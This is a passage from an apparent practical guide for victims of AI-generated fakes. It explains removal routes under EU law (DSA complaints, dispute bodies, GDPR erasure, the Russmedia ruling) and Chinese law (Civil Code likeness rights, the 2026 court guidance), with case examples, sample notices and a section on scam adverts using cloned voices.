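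Victims outside the EU have fewer options. A complaint under Article 53 goes to the regulator of the EU country where the complainant is, so a woman in Toronto cannot file one. She could ask an organisation in the EU to send the notice and complain in its own name.

### Complaining to the platform

An internal complaint is a request for the platform to reconsider. Qualified staff must supervise the decision, which can't be fully automated, and the platform must give reasons for it. The complaint should contain something new, such as a still from the fake next to the photo it was made from, because a moderator who sees the same evidence will probably reach the same result.

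Few complaints succeed. As a trusted flagger, HateAid filed 13 complaints in 2025, ten with X and three with Facebook, and two led to removal. HateAid's *Rights without reach* describes a larger test on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X between April 2024 and July 2025. HateAid reported 301 items that its lawyers considered illegal and filed 134 internal complaints. The success rate of these complaints fell from 24 per cent in 2024 to 7.2 per cent in 2025, when Instagram and TikTok accepted none.

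The 301 items were insults, hate speech and similar material, so these rates may not apply to sexual fakes. A complaint is still worth filing because it is free and usually quick. In 2025 Facebook and Instagram decided more than 90 per cent of HateAid's complaints in under three days.

Silence is harder to contest, because there may be no decision to complain about. YouTube sent no decision on 34 per cent of HateAid's reports in 2025. TikTok's confirmations appeared only in the app, without a reference number, and X's did not identify the reported post. A victim who doesn't take a screenshot of the completed form before submitting it may therefore be unable to prove that she sent a notice.

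The DSA doesn't define how long a platform may take before its delay counts as silence. For a sexual fake, two weeks seems a generous limit. After that, the victim can go to a dispute body. The Bulgarian Communications Regulation Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act* says people may do so when a platform has not addressed their report. The victim can also complain to the regulator about the silence.

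### Choosing a dispute body

A dispute body is a private or public organisation that a national regulator has certified to review platforms' decisions. The victim can choose any body that covers her platform, subject and language, even one in another EU country. If she wins, the platform pays the body's fees and her reasonable expenses. If she loses, she does not have to pay the platform's costs unless she clearly acted in bad faith. Article 21 doesn't seem to require an internal complaint first, but HateAid treated one as a precondition, so filing one first is safer.

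Both sides must take part in good faith, but the platform is free to ignore the result. It may also refuse to take part if a body has already settled a dispute about the same item on the same grounds.

The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists nine bodies. These five are the most relevant to AI fakes and accept cases in English or German:

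| Body | What it covers | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| User Rights (Germany) | Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, LinkedIn, Pinterest | Both |
| Platform Control (Germany) | Content illegal under German law and breaches of platforms' rules, on all very large platforms since May 2026 | Both |
| RTR (Austria) | Privacy, sexual content, fraud | German |
| ADR Center (Italy) | Non-consensual sharing, sexual content, fraud | Both |
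| ADR Point (Greece) | Non-consensual behaviour, privacy, fraud | Both |

Some of these bodies may be very slow. HateAid took 50 cases to four of them, and half had no decision after 90 days. The Maltese body ADROIT decided none of its 11 cases, and RTR decided one of 14. User Rights did much better. It found the content illegal in every case it closed, and the platforms removed 73 per cent of those items. HateAid did not test ADR Center, and it finished its test before Platform Control was certified.

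A victim should also consider which rules each body applies. If she wants worldwide removal, a finding that the video breaks the platform's own rules will help her more than a finding that it breaks German law. Appeals Centre Europe, an Irish body, applies only the platforms' own rules. It covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest.

### What Appeals Centre Europe's figures show

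Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026. The centre received more than 24,000 disputes, about half of them within its remit, and made over 10,200 decisions, which took 65 days on average. In 72 per cent of the decisions the platform had not supplied the content, so the centre found for the user by default without reviewing it.

Most of those cases were about suspended accounts. In disputes over content that a platform had left online, the kind a victim would bring, only about a third ended in a default decision. In these disputes, the centre can open the link itself if the platform sends nothing within 30 days.

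The centre reviewed about 2,160 decisions to leave content online and disagreed with the platform in 63 per cent of them. Two thirds concerned hate speech, where platforms did worse. Subtracting those cases gives the last column:

| Platform | Centre disagreed, all cases | Hate speech | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 547 of 770 (71%) | 418 of 565 (74%) | 129 of 205 (63%) |
| TikTok | 353 of 564 (63%) | 242 of 291 (83%) | 111 of 273 (41%) |
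| Facebook | 329 of 599 (55%) | 235 of 385 (61%) | 94 of 214 (44%) |
| YouTube | 121 of 227 (53%) | 111 of 192 (58%) | 10 of 35 (29%) |

The last column is a better guide for victims of fakes, though it mostly covers misinformation and violence. The closest categories are small. The centre disagreed with the platform in 11 of 18 cases about nudity and sexual activity, 36 of 45 about fraud and 15 of 30 about advertising. The centre has no figures on impersonation because it does not accept those disputes, and HateAid's study did not cover impersonation either.

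Even when a complaint succeeds, platforms often don't carry out the decision. The centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions in cases brought by three civil society groups and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. In one case from March 2026, somebody had used AI to make a newsreader appear to say false things about the war in Ukraine. The centre found that the video broke TikTok's rules, but it was still online in mid-April. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ had earlier reported better results for Meta, which by August 2025 had carried out around 100 of the decisions against it, about half of those it had responded to.

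### Complaining to the regulator and claiming compensation

Each EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, the regulator responsible for the DSA. Complaints to the coordinator must be about the platform's conduct, such as ignoring notices or hiding its complaint form. The coordinator can find that a platform broke the DSA without deciding whether a particular video should come down.

Meta, Google, TikTok and X have their EU headquarters in Ireland, and the country of the headquarters has most of the enforcement powers. A complaint from Berlin would therefore take this path:

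1. The Federal Network Agency, Germany's coordinator, assesses the complaint and may forward it to the Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, with its own opinion.
2. The Irish coordinator decides whether to investigate. It can order the platform to stop breaking the rules and fine it up to 6 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover.
3. If the German agency suspects a breach that harms users in Germany, it can formally ask the Irish coordinator to act. The Irish coordinator then has two months to reply.
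4. If no reply comes or the regulators disagree, the board of national coordinators can refer the matter to the European Commission, which has another two months to assess it.

The victim cannot insist on the last two steps. The Commission can also act on its own against the largest platforms, as in its proceedings over Grok.

HateAid made seven complaints, mostly to the German agency, which had 24 employees for all its DSA work. In several cases HateAid waited six or seven months to learn that the agency had forwarded the complaint to Ireland. One complaint against Meta moved faster. HateAid filed it in June 2025, and by mid-August the Irish coordinator had told the organization that the complaint was part of the Commission's existing proceedings.

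A company without an office in the EU must appoint a legal representative there, and the representative's country enforces the DSA against the company. If the company has not appointed one, any EU country can enforce it. This could let the German agency act against an offshore pornographic site without going through Ireland, if the DSA covers the site.

Article 54 lets users claim compensation for harm that a platform caused by breaking the DSA. If a platform ignored a valid notice for two months, the claim would be for the harm the delay caused, which may be hard to separate from the harm the fake itself caused. The victim would also have to prove that the notice arrived.

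### Using data protection law

A fake of an identifiable person is personal data under the GDPR. A sexual fake probably also counts as sensitive data, which has stronger protection. The law professor Lorna Woods notes in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity* (2025) that the EU's highest court treats claims about a person's sex life as sensitive even if they are false.

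The depicted person can ask the company responsible to erase the data. The request is free, and the company normally has one month to answer, or three if the request is complex. It may ask for proof of identity if it has reasonable doubts. It can refuse if freedom of expression requires publication, which might protect a satirical video of a minister but hardly a sexual fake of a private person. A request could read:

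> I am the woman whose face appears in the video at [web address]. The video is fake, and I did not consent to it. Please erase it under Article 17 of the GDPR and tell me within one month what you have done.

If the company refuses or does not reply, she can complain to the data protection authority where she lives or works. The authority can order the company to erase the video, and that order is binding, unlike a dispute body's decision. But if the company has its EU headquarters in Ireland, the Irish data protection authority normally leads the case, so this complaint may be just as slow. Neither HateAid nor Appeals Centre Europe measured this route, so there is little basis for estimating how often it works.

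### Whether platforms must check before publication

The EU Court of Justice strengthened the data protection route in a case against the Romanian company Russmedia Digital (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23*, 2025). In August 2018, an unidentified person placed an advert on the company's online marketplace that falsely said a woman offered sexual services and included her photos and telephone number. Russmedia removed the advert within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it.

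A Romanian court awarded a woman €7,000 over an advert on an online marketplace that contained her personal data. An appeal court overturned the award because it considered that the company only hosted the advert. In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice disagreed, holding that the marketplace was itself responsible for the personal data in the advert. Korpisaari (2026), in *The CJEU's Russmedia Judgment*, explains that the marketplace may share this responsibility with the person who posted the advert. The court relied partly on the marketplace's terms, which let it copy, change and pass on users' adverts for its own purposes.

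The marketplace must therefore identify adverts with sensitive data before publishing them, and check that the advertiser is the person shown or has that person's explicit consent. Otherwise, it must normally refuse the advert. It must also take measures against other sites copying these adverts. The hosting exemption in the EU's older e-commerce law does not release it from these duties. The Romanian courts still have to apply the ruling to the woman's claim.

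Lawyers disagree about whether the same duties apply to ordinary posts on social media. Cisse and O'Connell's *Does Russmedia mean indeterminate liability for online platforms?* (2026) accepts that the ruling may be confined to its facts but sees little in its reasoning that excludes other platforms. Woods points out that many services have similarly broad terms, allow anonymous posts and earn money from advertising. She thinks the ruling could also apply to intimate images. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) goes further and argues that a platform can be responsible for any personal data in users' posts, sensitive or not.

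A LexBlog commentary urges caution because the case involved a severe breach of privacy, sensitive data and a marketplace. The ruling also interpreted the older law, and the DSA uses different wording for its relationship to the GDPR. Woods considers the effect of this unclear, while the German law firm Loschelder (2026) expects the GDPR to prevail over the DSA's exemption as well.

To find sensitive data, a platform would probably have to scan every post, but EU law forbids general monitoring duties. The court said the checks it required were not general monitoring but, as Woods notes, did not explain why. Identity checks could also end anonymous posting, which many lawful users depend on. According to Captain Compliance's *The EU’s Top Court Just Redrew the Lines*, Hamburg's data protection authority takes a middle position, in which a social media platform's duties depend on the type of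 account, the content and the severity of the possible harm.

The best argument for checks is the Romanian case, where removal within an hour was too late. A sensible compromise would be to require platforms to block copies of fakes they have already removed, which is much easier than vetting every new post. Germany's Federal Court of Justice may soon have to decide a similar question. The politician Renate Künast sued Meta over a meme that combined her photo with an invented quote. Meta had deleted the reported meme but refused to prevent similar ones, and she won in the lower courts. The European Audiovisual Observatory reported that the Federal Court had paused the case to wait for the Russmedia ruling. Loschelder described the case as still pending in June 2026.

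### The woman in Berlin

She begins with the two copies left on the US-run platform, one blocked only in Germany and one that the platform refused to remove. HateAid sent the earlier notices, so the right to complain belongs to it. She therefore sends her own notice about both copies and gets the same answers.

In her internal complaint, she puts her selfie next to a still from the version the platform refused to remove and points out that the earrings and lighting match. For the blocked copy, she argues that the platform's own rules ban it everywhere. Suppose the platform rejects both complaints within three days.

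If Appeals Centre Europe covers the platform, it is a good choice because she wants worldwide removal. She should file both disputes under nudity and sexual activity, since the centre does not accept impersonation cases. Its staff in Ireland should be able to open the copy blocked in Germany. If the centre finds for her on both after 65 days, and the platform deletes the refused copy worldwide but does nothing about the other, she could add the ignored decision to a complaint to the Federal Network Agency.

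The ten pornographic sites have sent her no decisions, and some may be too small to need a complaint system. She sends each an erasure request and, after a month, complains to Berlin's data protection authority about those that have not complied. She also reports their silence to the Federal Network Agency and asks it to check whether they have a legal representative in the EU.

Fourteen copies are still online: ten on pornographic sites, three on the Chinese app, and one that only viewers outside Germany can see.

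## Getting a fake removed from a Chinese platform

Chinese law gives the person shown in an AI fake a clear right to object. A sexual fake may also be easier to remove from a Chinese app than from many Western sites, because China bans all pornography. Victims abroad face mostly practical problems, since the forms are in Chinese and are often designed for people with a Chinese phone number and identity card. There seem to be no published figures on how individual complaints turn out.

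### The rules that give a victim a claim

The most useful law is the Civil Code, in force since 2021. Article 1019 forbids people to make, use or publish somebody's likeness without consent, and it lists forgery with information technology as one way to infringe a person's right to their likeness. The victim doesn't have to show that the uploader made money. Article 1023 extends the same protection to voices. Exceptions for news reporting and other uses in the public interest could cover a report that shows a fake to expose it.

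Article 1195 is China's version of notice and takedown. A platform that receives a notice with preliminary evidence and the sender's real identity must promptly take "necessary measures", such as deleting the post or disabling the link. The Code sets no deadline in hours, but a platform that doesn't act promptly shares liability with the uploader for the additional harm.

A separate law on personal information protects facial features as biometric data. It applies to data processing in China, whatever the person's nationality.

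In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, told judges how to apply these laws to AI. Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) reports that creating or distributing a recognisable digital replica of someone without consent infringes that person's rights. The guidance, known as the Opinion, has three parts that matter most to a victim:

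- Article 4 covers faces and voices. Using recordings of somebody's voice to train a tool that produces a recognisable imitation is an infringement too.
- Article 7 covers AI tools. A company that receives a notice and doesn't promptly stop its tool from generating the infringing content is liable for the harm.
- Article 8 covers injunctions, which are court orders to stop doing something.

人民法院报's *以人为本智能向善* (2026), an article in the court system's newspaper, explains that Article 7 borrows the notice rule from the Civil Code. A victim can therefore write to the company whose tool produced the fake as well as to the app that shows it. This is useful if new versions keep appearing, provided that she knows which tool the maker used and Chinese courts have jurisdiction over the company.

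Bhatia (2026) points out in *China's Top Court Made Recognisability the Deepfake Test*, a blog post for a company that sells deepfake detection, that the Opinion is guidance for judges, not a binding interpretation of the law. The court's announcement also gives no starting date. A victim's notice should therefore rely on the Civil Code and cite the Opinion only in support.

### The rules that only the state can enforce

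China also has detailed rules for companies that offer AI tools and for the platforms that carry their output. The first set covers "deep synthesis", the official term for generating or altering content with AI and similar technology. AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), an English summary of the rules in force since January 2023, mentions notifying people whose biometric information is edited and labelling the results.

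Under the consent rule, a company whose tool edits faces or voices must prompt its users to inform the person concerned and get their separate consent, but it doesn't have to check that they did. Other articles require companies to verify users' identities before letting them publish, and to run a complaint channel with a published procedure and response time.

The second set, AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), took effect in September 2025. AI content needs a label that viewers can see and another in the file's metadata (hidden information stored with it). Uploaders must declare AI content, and platforms must check for labels and add a notice where necessary. A user can ask a tool's provider for a version without the visible label. The provider must then record who received it and keep that record for at least six months. After that the record may be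 deleted, so a victim who hopes to identify the maker has reason to act sooner.

Labels do little to get a fake removed. Bhatia notes that metadata can disappear when a platform re-encodes a file, and a hostile user can crop out the visible label. If the victim complains only that a fake has no label, the platform may add one and leave the video up.

A third set of rules may follow. In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published draft rules on digital humans, which *Digital Human Information Services Regulated* (Tang, 2026) describes as virtual figures that simulate human appearance. The draft would require consent for the use of a person's likeness, according to The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026). After the consultation closed on 6 May, Digital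 Policy Alert (2026), which tracks technology laws, listed the regulator as still processing the comments. No final version seems to have appeared since.

| Rule | What the victim can do with it |
|---|---|
| Civil Code | Send the platform a notice, apply for an injunction, or sue |
| Personal information law | Ask for deletion of her data, or sue |
| Deep synthesis provisions | Use the complaint channel and report a breach, which the authorities may punish |
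| Labelling measures | Report a breach, which the authorities may punish |
| Draft on digital humans | Nothing yet |

### Making a complaint

Chinese apps generally offer two ways to request removal. Any user can report a post that breaks the rules (举报). Someone who believes a post infringes their own rights can file an infringement complaint (侵权投诉), which usually requires proof of identity.

For a sexual fake, it is sensible to start with the first route and choose the pornography category, because the moderator then doesn't have to decide whether the woman in the video is real, who she is or whether she consented. An advert or an impostor account usually needs the second route, because a moderator can't tell from the post alone that the person shown did not consent.

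A notice under Article 1195 should include the web address or the post's share link, the uploader's account name, the original photo or recording, and a copy of an identity document. In English, it could read:

> I am the woman whose face appears in the video at [link]. The video is an AI fake, and I did not consent to it. It infringes my right to my likeness (肖像权) under Article 1019 of the Civil Code. Under Article 1195, please delete it and all identical copies. I attach my identity document, my original photograph and screenshots.

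The person being impersonated should send the removal request in Chinese. A plain screenshot is easy to dispute in court. An article by lawyers who act for celebrities recommends captures with a verified timestamp (Chambers, 2026).

The platform has to forward the victim's notice to the uploader. As with an American copyright notice, a victim who fears the uploader should have a lawyer sign it and ask the platform to withhold her documents. The uploader can respond with a statement that he has infringed nothing, along with evidence and his real identity. The platform then passes this to the victim and must restore the post unless she shows within a reasonable time that she has sued or complained to the authorities. The American rule is stricter and accepts only a court case. If her notice was wrong, she may owe the uploader or the platform compensation.

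If the platform doesn't act, she can report it to the CAC's reporting centre at 12377.cn or by phone on 12377. According to Chambers, the CAC has also set up a channel for complaints about internet fraud and the misuse of AI. The CAC can order a platform to act, but it won't award her anything, and she has no practical way to make it take up her case. She can also report false adverts to the market regulator, and fraud or pornographic fakes to the police.

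The last step is to go to court. China has internet courts in Hangzhou, Beijing and Guangzhou that handle cases online from filing to judgment. They hear only certain kinds of dispute with a link to their own city, so a lawyer should check whether the claim belongs in an ordinary court instead.

A victim who can't wait for a judgment can ask for an injunction under Article 997 of the Civil Code. She must have evidence of the infringement and show that delay would cause harm that is hard to repair. *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (刘, 2026), a China Youth Daily report on the Opinion, quotes a court official's example of a person depicted in a sexual fake. The court can order the uploader to stop, and the platform and the AI company to take measures against further harm.

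*技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), an article in the court system's newspaper, 人民法院报, explains that the Opinion includes this because victims face difficulties of proof, missing complaint channels and high legal costs. The article acknowledges problems with the earlier steps, but an injunction still requires an application, evidence and usually a lawyer. There do not seem to be any figures yet on how many victims of AI fakes have obtained one.

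### Without a Chinese phone number or identity card

The Civil Code does not limit notices to Chinese citizens. Article 1195 requires real identity information and does not specify a Chinese identity card, so a passport should be enough. But the platform's form may accept only a Chinese identity number or send a verification code to a Chinese phone number.

Some apps are more open than others. Xiaohongshu, a photo and video app, accepts foreign phone numbers, as hundreds of thousands of Americans discovered when they joined it in January 2025. On other apps, a victim can try these routes:

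- write to the contact address in the app's terms or privacy policy, with a passport copy and a Chinese translation of the notice
- authorise a lawyer or a trusted person in China to complain from their own account
- contact the company's foreign branch, if it has one, although this branch may say that it doesn't run the Chinese app

Chambers says that its lawyers prepare a package for clients in advance, with a power of attorney, proof of identity and evidence that the public knows the client. An ordinary person can replace the last item with her own social media profile and the photo that the fake copies.

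Han Kun Law Offices' *新法规目录* (2026) lists a February 2026 document from the CAC and other agencies on making digital services more convenient. The document may not help people outside China much, since its title refers to foreigners who enter the country.

Under 2021 rules from the Supreme People's Court, foreigners can file civil cases online from abroad, and the court can check a passport manually if the system fails to verify it. Foreigners can also appoint a Chinese lawyer during a video call with a judge, which may mean they don't need to have the power of attorney notarised and certified at home. Foreign lawyers can't represent them in a Chinese court.

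Under China's law on cross-border disputes, the court judges an online infringement of personality rights by the law of the place where the victim habitually lives. A judge in Beijing may therefore have to apply German law in a case brought by a woman who lives in Berlin. That should not hurt her case, since German law also requires consent, but it may slow the case down because the court itself has to find out what German law says. She could instead sue at home, though a foreign judgment can be hard to enforce in China.

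### Olga Loiek's clones

Olga Loiek, a Ukrainian student at the University of Pennsylvania, started a YouTube channel in late 2023. Soon afterwards, viewers told her they had seen her on Chinese social media. She found videos on apps including Xiaohongshu and Bilibili in which AI copies of her face spoke fluent Mandarin. The copies posed as Russian women with names such as Natasha, praised the friendship between China and Russia, and sold Russian sweets and other goods. Reuters reported in 2024 that these accounts had hundreds of thousands of followers, far more than Loiek had.

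Her case shows how few of the tools in the earlier sections apply to a clothed impersonation in China. The videos didn't show her nude, so neither the US 48-hour rule nor StopNCII would have applied. They were on apps she didn't use, in a language she would not have searched in, and she learned of them only because strangers wrote to her.

She did have a claim under Chinese law, because the Civil Code's rules on likeness were already in force and her YouTube videos would show where the face came from. A Chinese court would probably have looked to American law on the use of her face, because she lived in Pennsylvania. The labelling measures, which came later, would now require a notice on such videos, but they don't stop a clone labelled as AI from selling sweets.

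She also could not count on the censors for help, because the clones repeated a message about Russia that the Chinese government promotes. Somebody in her position has to base a complaint on the use of her face and on misleading adverts, not on politics.

### What the courts have decided

Chinese courts ask whether the relevant public can recognise the person. The copy does not have to be exact. Chambers explains that recognition by a particular group, such as people in one profession, is enough.

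The Beijing Internet Court decided the first case about an AI voice in April 2024. A voice actor named Yin had made recordings under a licence, and the company that owned them let another firm use them to train a text-to-speech tool. The court held that the synthetic voice was close enough to Yin's in timbre, intonation and style for the public to connect it with her. The licence did not include the right to clone her voice. The court ordered two of the companies to pay her 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000. The Supreme People's Court later named it a "typical case", which SLW's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Designates Generative AI Case as Typical* compares to marking an American case as a precedent.

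The 2025 case of a teacher named Li is more encouraging for people who aren't famous. A company combined her picture with an AI imitation of her voice to sell educational books. She was known only within education, but the court found that viewers in that field would probably believe she endorsed the books. It held that the company had infringed her rights in her likeness and voice.

In 2026 the actress Dilraba Dilmurat won a case against two media companies over a character given her face by an AI face swap. The image differed from her real appearance in some ways, but the court relied on online discussions in which viewers had identified the character as her. Private individuals rarely have such evidence, but statements from friends or colleagues who recognised them might serve the same purpose.

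The test doesn't cover people who can't be recognised in the fake. In an earlier case, a face-swapping app turned videos of the plaintiffs into templates, and users replaced the plaintiffs' faces with their own. The court found no infringement of their likeness because nobody could recognise them, but it did find that the company had unlawfully processed their facial data. The same reasoning could help someone whose body or video appears in a fake under another person's face.

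Criminal courts can impose much harsher penalties. Chambers describes a 2023 case in which a court sentenced a man to seven years and three months in prison and fined him 60,000 yuan for making and distributing pornographic face-swap videos of celebrities and ordinary people.

Courts and lawyers chose to publicise these cases, and the plaintiffs were mostly professionals with evidence of their reputation. Zhao notes in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that Chinese courts have sometimes reached different outcomes on AI harms. Bhatia, citing the news site Rest of World, reports roughly 700 AI face-theft cases at the Guangzhou Internet Court in three years.

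### Wen Zhengrong and the government's campaigns

In November 2025 the actress Wen Zhengrong appeared to be hosting three early-morning shopping broadcasts at once, in different clothes and with different products. *China moves against AI-generated misleading marketing content* (Jiang, 2025) reports that the hosts were AI copies of her face and voice that merchants were using to sell their goods. According to Chinese press reports, Wen joined one of the broadcasts and asked who she was if the host was Wen Zhengrong, and the account blocked her.

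About a week after the story broke, the CAC announced that it had penalised a batch of such accounts and had so far punished more than 11,000 impersonation accounts. This was fast, but it followed a national scandal about a television star, and the announcement doesn't indicate how long someone less famous would have waited.

Under the Opinion, customers can also claim punitive damages if a seller uses a fake celebrity to defraud them. The money goes to the buyers, so the depicted person benefits only if the damages make such adverts less profitable. Regulators can act as well. In 2025, Beijing's market regulator treated an advert with a deepfake of a well-known state television host as false advertising.

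The CAC runs campaigns against the misuse of AI every year. TechNode reported in February 2026 that a campaign against unlabelled AI content had led to penalties for 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items. By July, the first phase of another campaign had removed over six million items, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the Chinese law firm 植德律师事务所. In early September the authorities reported 5.6 million illegal posts and 49,000 accounts. They also removed or penalised 2,400 apps, according to the OECD's automatically generated summary, *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content*. Bhatia instead describes the 49,000 accounts as spread across more than 2,400 sites and apps, which seems more plausible. The July and September totals may overlap, so they can't simply be added together.

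These figures count deleted items, so they do not show what share of victims' complaints succeeded or how long the process took. They also combine fakes of real people with invented news, violent material and content harmful to children. Some items may have been removed because software found them or an official asked, without any complaint from the person shown. The authorities do not report how many requests they refused or how many came from abroad.

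ByteDance, which owns the video app Douyin, has removed more than 85,000 videos with unauthorised AI faces or voices since the start of 2026, according to Bhatia, who again cites Rest of World. This figure is closer to what a victim needs to know, but again nobody outside the company knows how many people complained.

### A victim in China and a platform abroad

A woman in Shanghai who finds a sexual fake of herself on X has a claim under Chinese law, but X is based outside China and blocked there. Her relatives in Canada can see the video even if her neighbours may never see it.

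She may not be able to open the link without a VPN, and China fines some people for using unapproved ones. It is safer to ask someone abroad to record the web address, take the screenshots and check later whether the video is gone. With her authorisation, that person can also send the notices.

She can use most of the routes in the earlier sections, because the platform's own rules, the US 48-hour rule, EU notices and StopNCII don't depend on where she lives.

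A complaint to the CAC would probably achieve less. The agency has little leverage over a company with no business in China, and blocking the page there would leave the video online everywhere else.

Chinese courts and police can help if the uploader lives in China. A court can issue an injunction ordering the uploader to delete the post from the foreign site, and the police can investigate the uploader there. In *Deepfake Risks Are Escalating, What Can Be Done?*, Xin and Wang (2026) of Fudan University warn that suspects in China often change servers and hide behind anonymous identities, and that electronic evidence is easy to alter or destroy. They want law enforcement agencies to cooperate better across borders, and a quicker and cheaper procedure for victims.

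### Speed and censorship

The Chinese system has advantages for victims. Platforms have a strong reason to remove content the regulator dislikes, because it can punish them. Apps must verify their users, so a company in China often knows who posted a fake, even if the public doesn't. Victims can ask for measures against the AI tool as well as the post.

The deep synthesis rules (*互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定*) also require companies to keep to the "correct political direction" and forbid uses that damage the "national image". A satirical video of an official could break these rules even if nobody would mistake it for real, and identity checks give its maker little chance of staying anonymous. The campaign totals do not separate such videos from fakes that hurt a private person.

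It is hard to say how much of the speed depends on censorship. China can find and delete millions of posts quickly because of a system it built largely to control speech, and it would be difficult to copy only the part that helps remove fakes. But the Civil Code's right to one's own face and voice, duty to act on notices, and quick injunction don't depend on that system. They could all work in a country with a free press, and several countries have similar rules.

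The censorship also has a drawback for individual victims, because officials choose the campaign's targets. Help comes quickly when a fake embarrasses the authorities or fills the news, but may come slowly or not at all when it doesn't. If a campaign is running, foreign victims should use it and mention it in their complaint, but rely on the notice.

### The woman in Berlin

Three copies of the sexual video are on a Chinese app. A Mandarin-speaking friend helps her save the links, account names and screenshots, and reports all three copies as pornography.

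Suppose the platform deletes two of them within a few days. The third shows only her face and shoulders, with a caption on where to find the rest, and the platform replies that it is not pornographic. She then pays a Chinese lawyer to send a notice about her likeness, with a copy of her passport and the selfie the maker used. The lawyer gives the law firm's address and asks the platform not to pass on the passport.

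The platform deletes the clip, and the uploader does not object. If the platform had ignored the notice for two weeks, the lawyer could have reported the platform to the CAC and advised her on an injunction. Her friend searches the company's overseas app and finds no copies.

The caption led to one of the pornographic sites already in her log, so the Chinese uploader may have been advertising it. She records the connection because it may help identify whoever runs the site. Eleven copies are still online: ten on pornographic sites and the one that only viewers outside Germany can see. The advert with her cloned voice is still running too.

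## Removing false adverts, cloned voices and impostor accounts

Neither the US 48-hour rule nor StopNCII covers the advert with the Berlin woman's cloned voice, because it isn't sexual. Such fakes fall under a mixture of older laws. IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026), an overview from an EU advice service, finds that even EU countries do not share one legal model.

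### Grounds for a complaint

| Ground | What the victim has to show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Platform's own rules on scams and impersonation | The fake imitates her and she did not agree to it | The platform decides, often without asking her anything |
| Likeness and personality rights | People can recognise her face or voice | Some countries protect faces but not voices |
| Defamation | The fake attributes something false to her that harms her reputation | Praise for a harmless hand cream may not harm it |
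| Consumer and advertising law | The advert misleads buyers | Buyers, competitors or consumer groups may have to bring the case |
| Fraud | Somebody lied to obtain money | The police will look first for buyers who lost money |

German law is fairly strong on the second ground. In August 2025 a Berlin court ordered a YouTuber to pay €4,000 to Manfred Lehmann, the German dubbing voice of Bruce Willis, for using an AI imitation of that voice in two videos. Chinese courts have reached similar results. A victim who is not famous has the same right in Germany but may find it harder to prove that listeners recognised her.

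She can also use the law of a country where the advert runs. According to IP Helpdesk, France makes it an offence to publish AI-generated images or words of a person without their consent, unless it is obvious or stated that they are artificial. This offence would suit a cloned voice in an advert aimed at France.

Some countries also have an advertising complaints body. In Britain, the Advertising Standards Authority passes reports of scam adverts to the large platforms, which can remove them.

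### Reporting a scam advert

As with sexual fakes, the victim should save everything before she reports it.

1. Ask whoever saw the advert for a screen recording with sound, the advertiser's name, and the links to the advert and to the page it opens.
2. Search the platform's advert archive. The DSA requires the largest platforms to keep a public archive of adverts shown in the EU until a year after each last ran. It names the payer and gives the dates and the main targeting criteria.
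3. Save every version, with the payer's name. If a platform removes an advert for breaking the law or its rules, the archive must drop the advert's content and the payer's name.
4. Report the advert as a scam through its own menu, and report the advertiser's account separately.
5. Send an EU notice about illegal content.

A notice about a cloned voice has to explain something that a moderator cannot hear. It could read:

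> The voice in this advert is an AI clone of mine. I never recorded these words and do not endorse the product. German law protects my voice as part of my right of personality (BGB, sections 823 and 1004). Please remove the advert and every version with the same content. I attach a recording of my real voice.

YouTube has a separate privacy form for AI content that imitates somebody's face or voice. YouTube normally gives the uploader 48 hours to act before its staff review the complaint, and they consider whether the video is realistic, labelled or a parody. It does not promise to remove the video within that time.

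### Why the adverts come back

An advert does not have to appear on a public page. The advertiser chooses an audience, such as people over 60 in Austria, and the platform's software shows the advert to those most likely to click, so a 30-year-old woman in Berlin may never see an advert that uses her voice. Advert archives help only partly, because she can search them by advertiser or keyword but not by voice.

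Scammers expect to lose adverts, so they run many versions at once from several accounts, some of them stolen. Removing one advert therefore does little to stop them. They may also show the platform's reviewers a harmless web page while sending ordinary users to the scam. By the time a moderator reads the victim's notice, the advert may have ended and been replaced by one with a different link.

Removing advertiser accounts should work better than removing single adverts. Google reported that in 2024 it suspended more than 700,000 advertiser accounts over scams that impersonated public figures, and that reports of such adverts then fell by 90 per cent. The fall is encouraging, but it reflects only adverts that somebody recognised as fake and reported.

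Platforms also earn money from these adverts until they remove them. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Meta had internally projected that about 10 per cent of its 2024 revenue would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. According to Reuters, Meta banned advertisers only if its systems were at least 95 per cent certain of fraud. Meta called the revenue estimate rough and too broad.

### Tools that search for a face

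Meta and YouTube have built tools that look for a person's face without waiting for a report. Meta's system, which it began testing in 2024, checks adverts that Meta already suspects are scams. If an advert shows a public figure, the software compares the face with that person's Facebook and Instagram profile pictures. Meta blocks the advert if the faces match and the advert is a scam. Meta says it deletes the facial data after each comparison. It extended the system to Britain and the EU in March 2025, where public figures have to opt in. Meta chose whom to include, so an ordinary victim could not sign up.

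In October 2025, YouTube opened its likeness detection to creators in its Partner Program, which shares advertising income with channels and operates in more than 120 countries. A creator submits an identity document and a short video of their face. YouTube lists videos that seem to contain that face, and the creator decides whether to request removal. YouTube has since widened access, so a victim without a channel may want to check the current conditions.

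Neither Meta's tool nor YouTube's was designed at launch to find cloned voices. Meta's depends on the advert looking suspicious, and YouTube's leaves creators to sort fakes from genuine clips. Both also require victims to trust a large company with a face scan, which some people will reasonably refuse to do.

### The Hirschhausen decision

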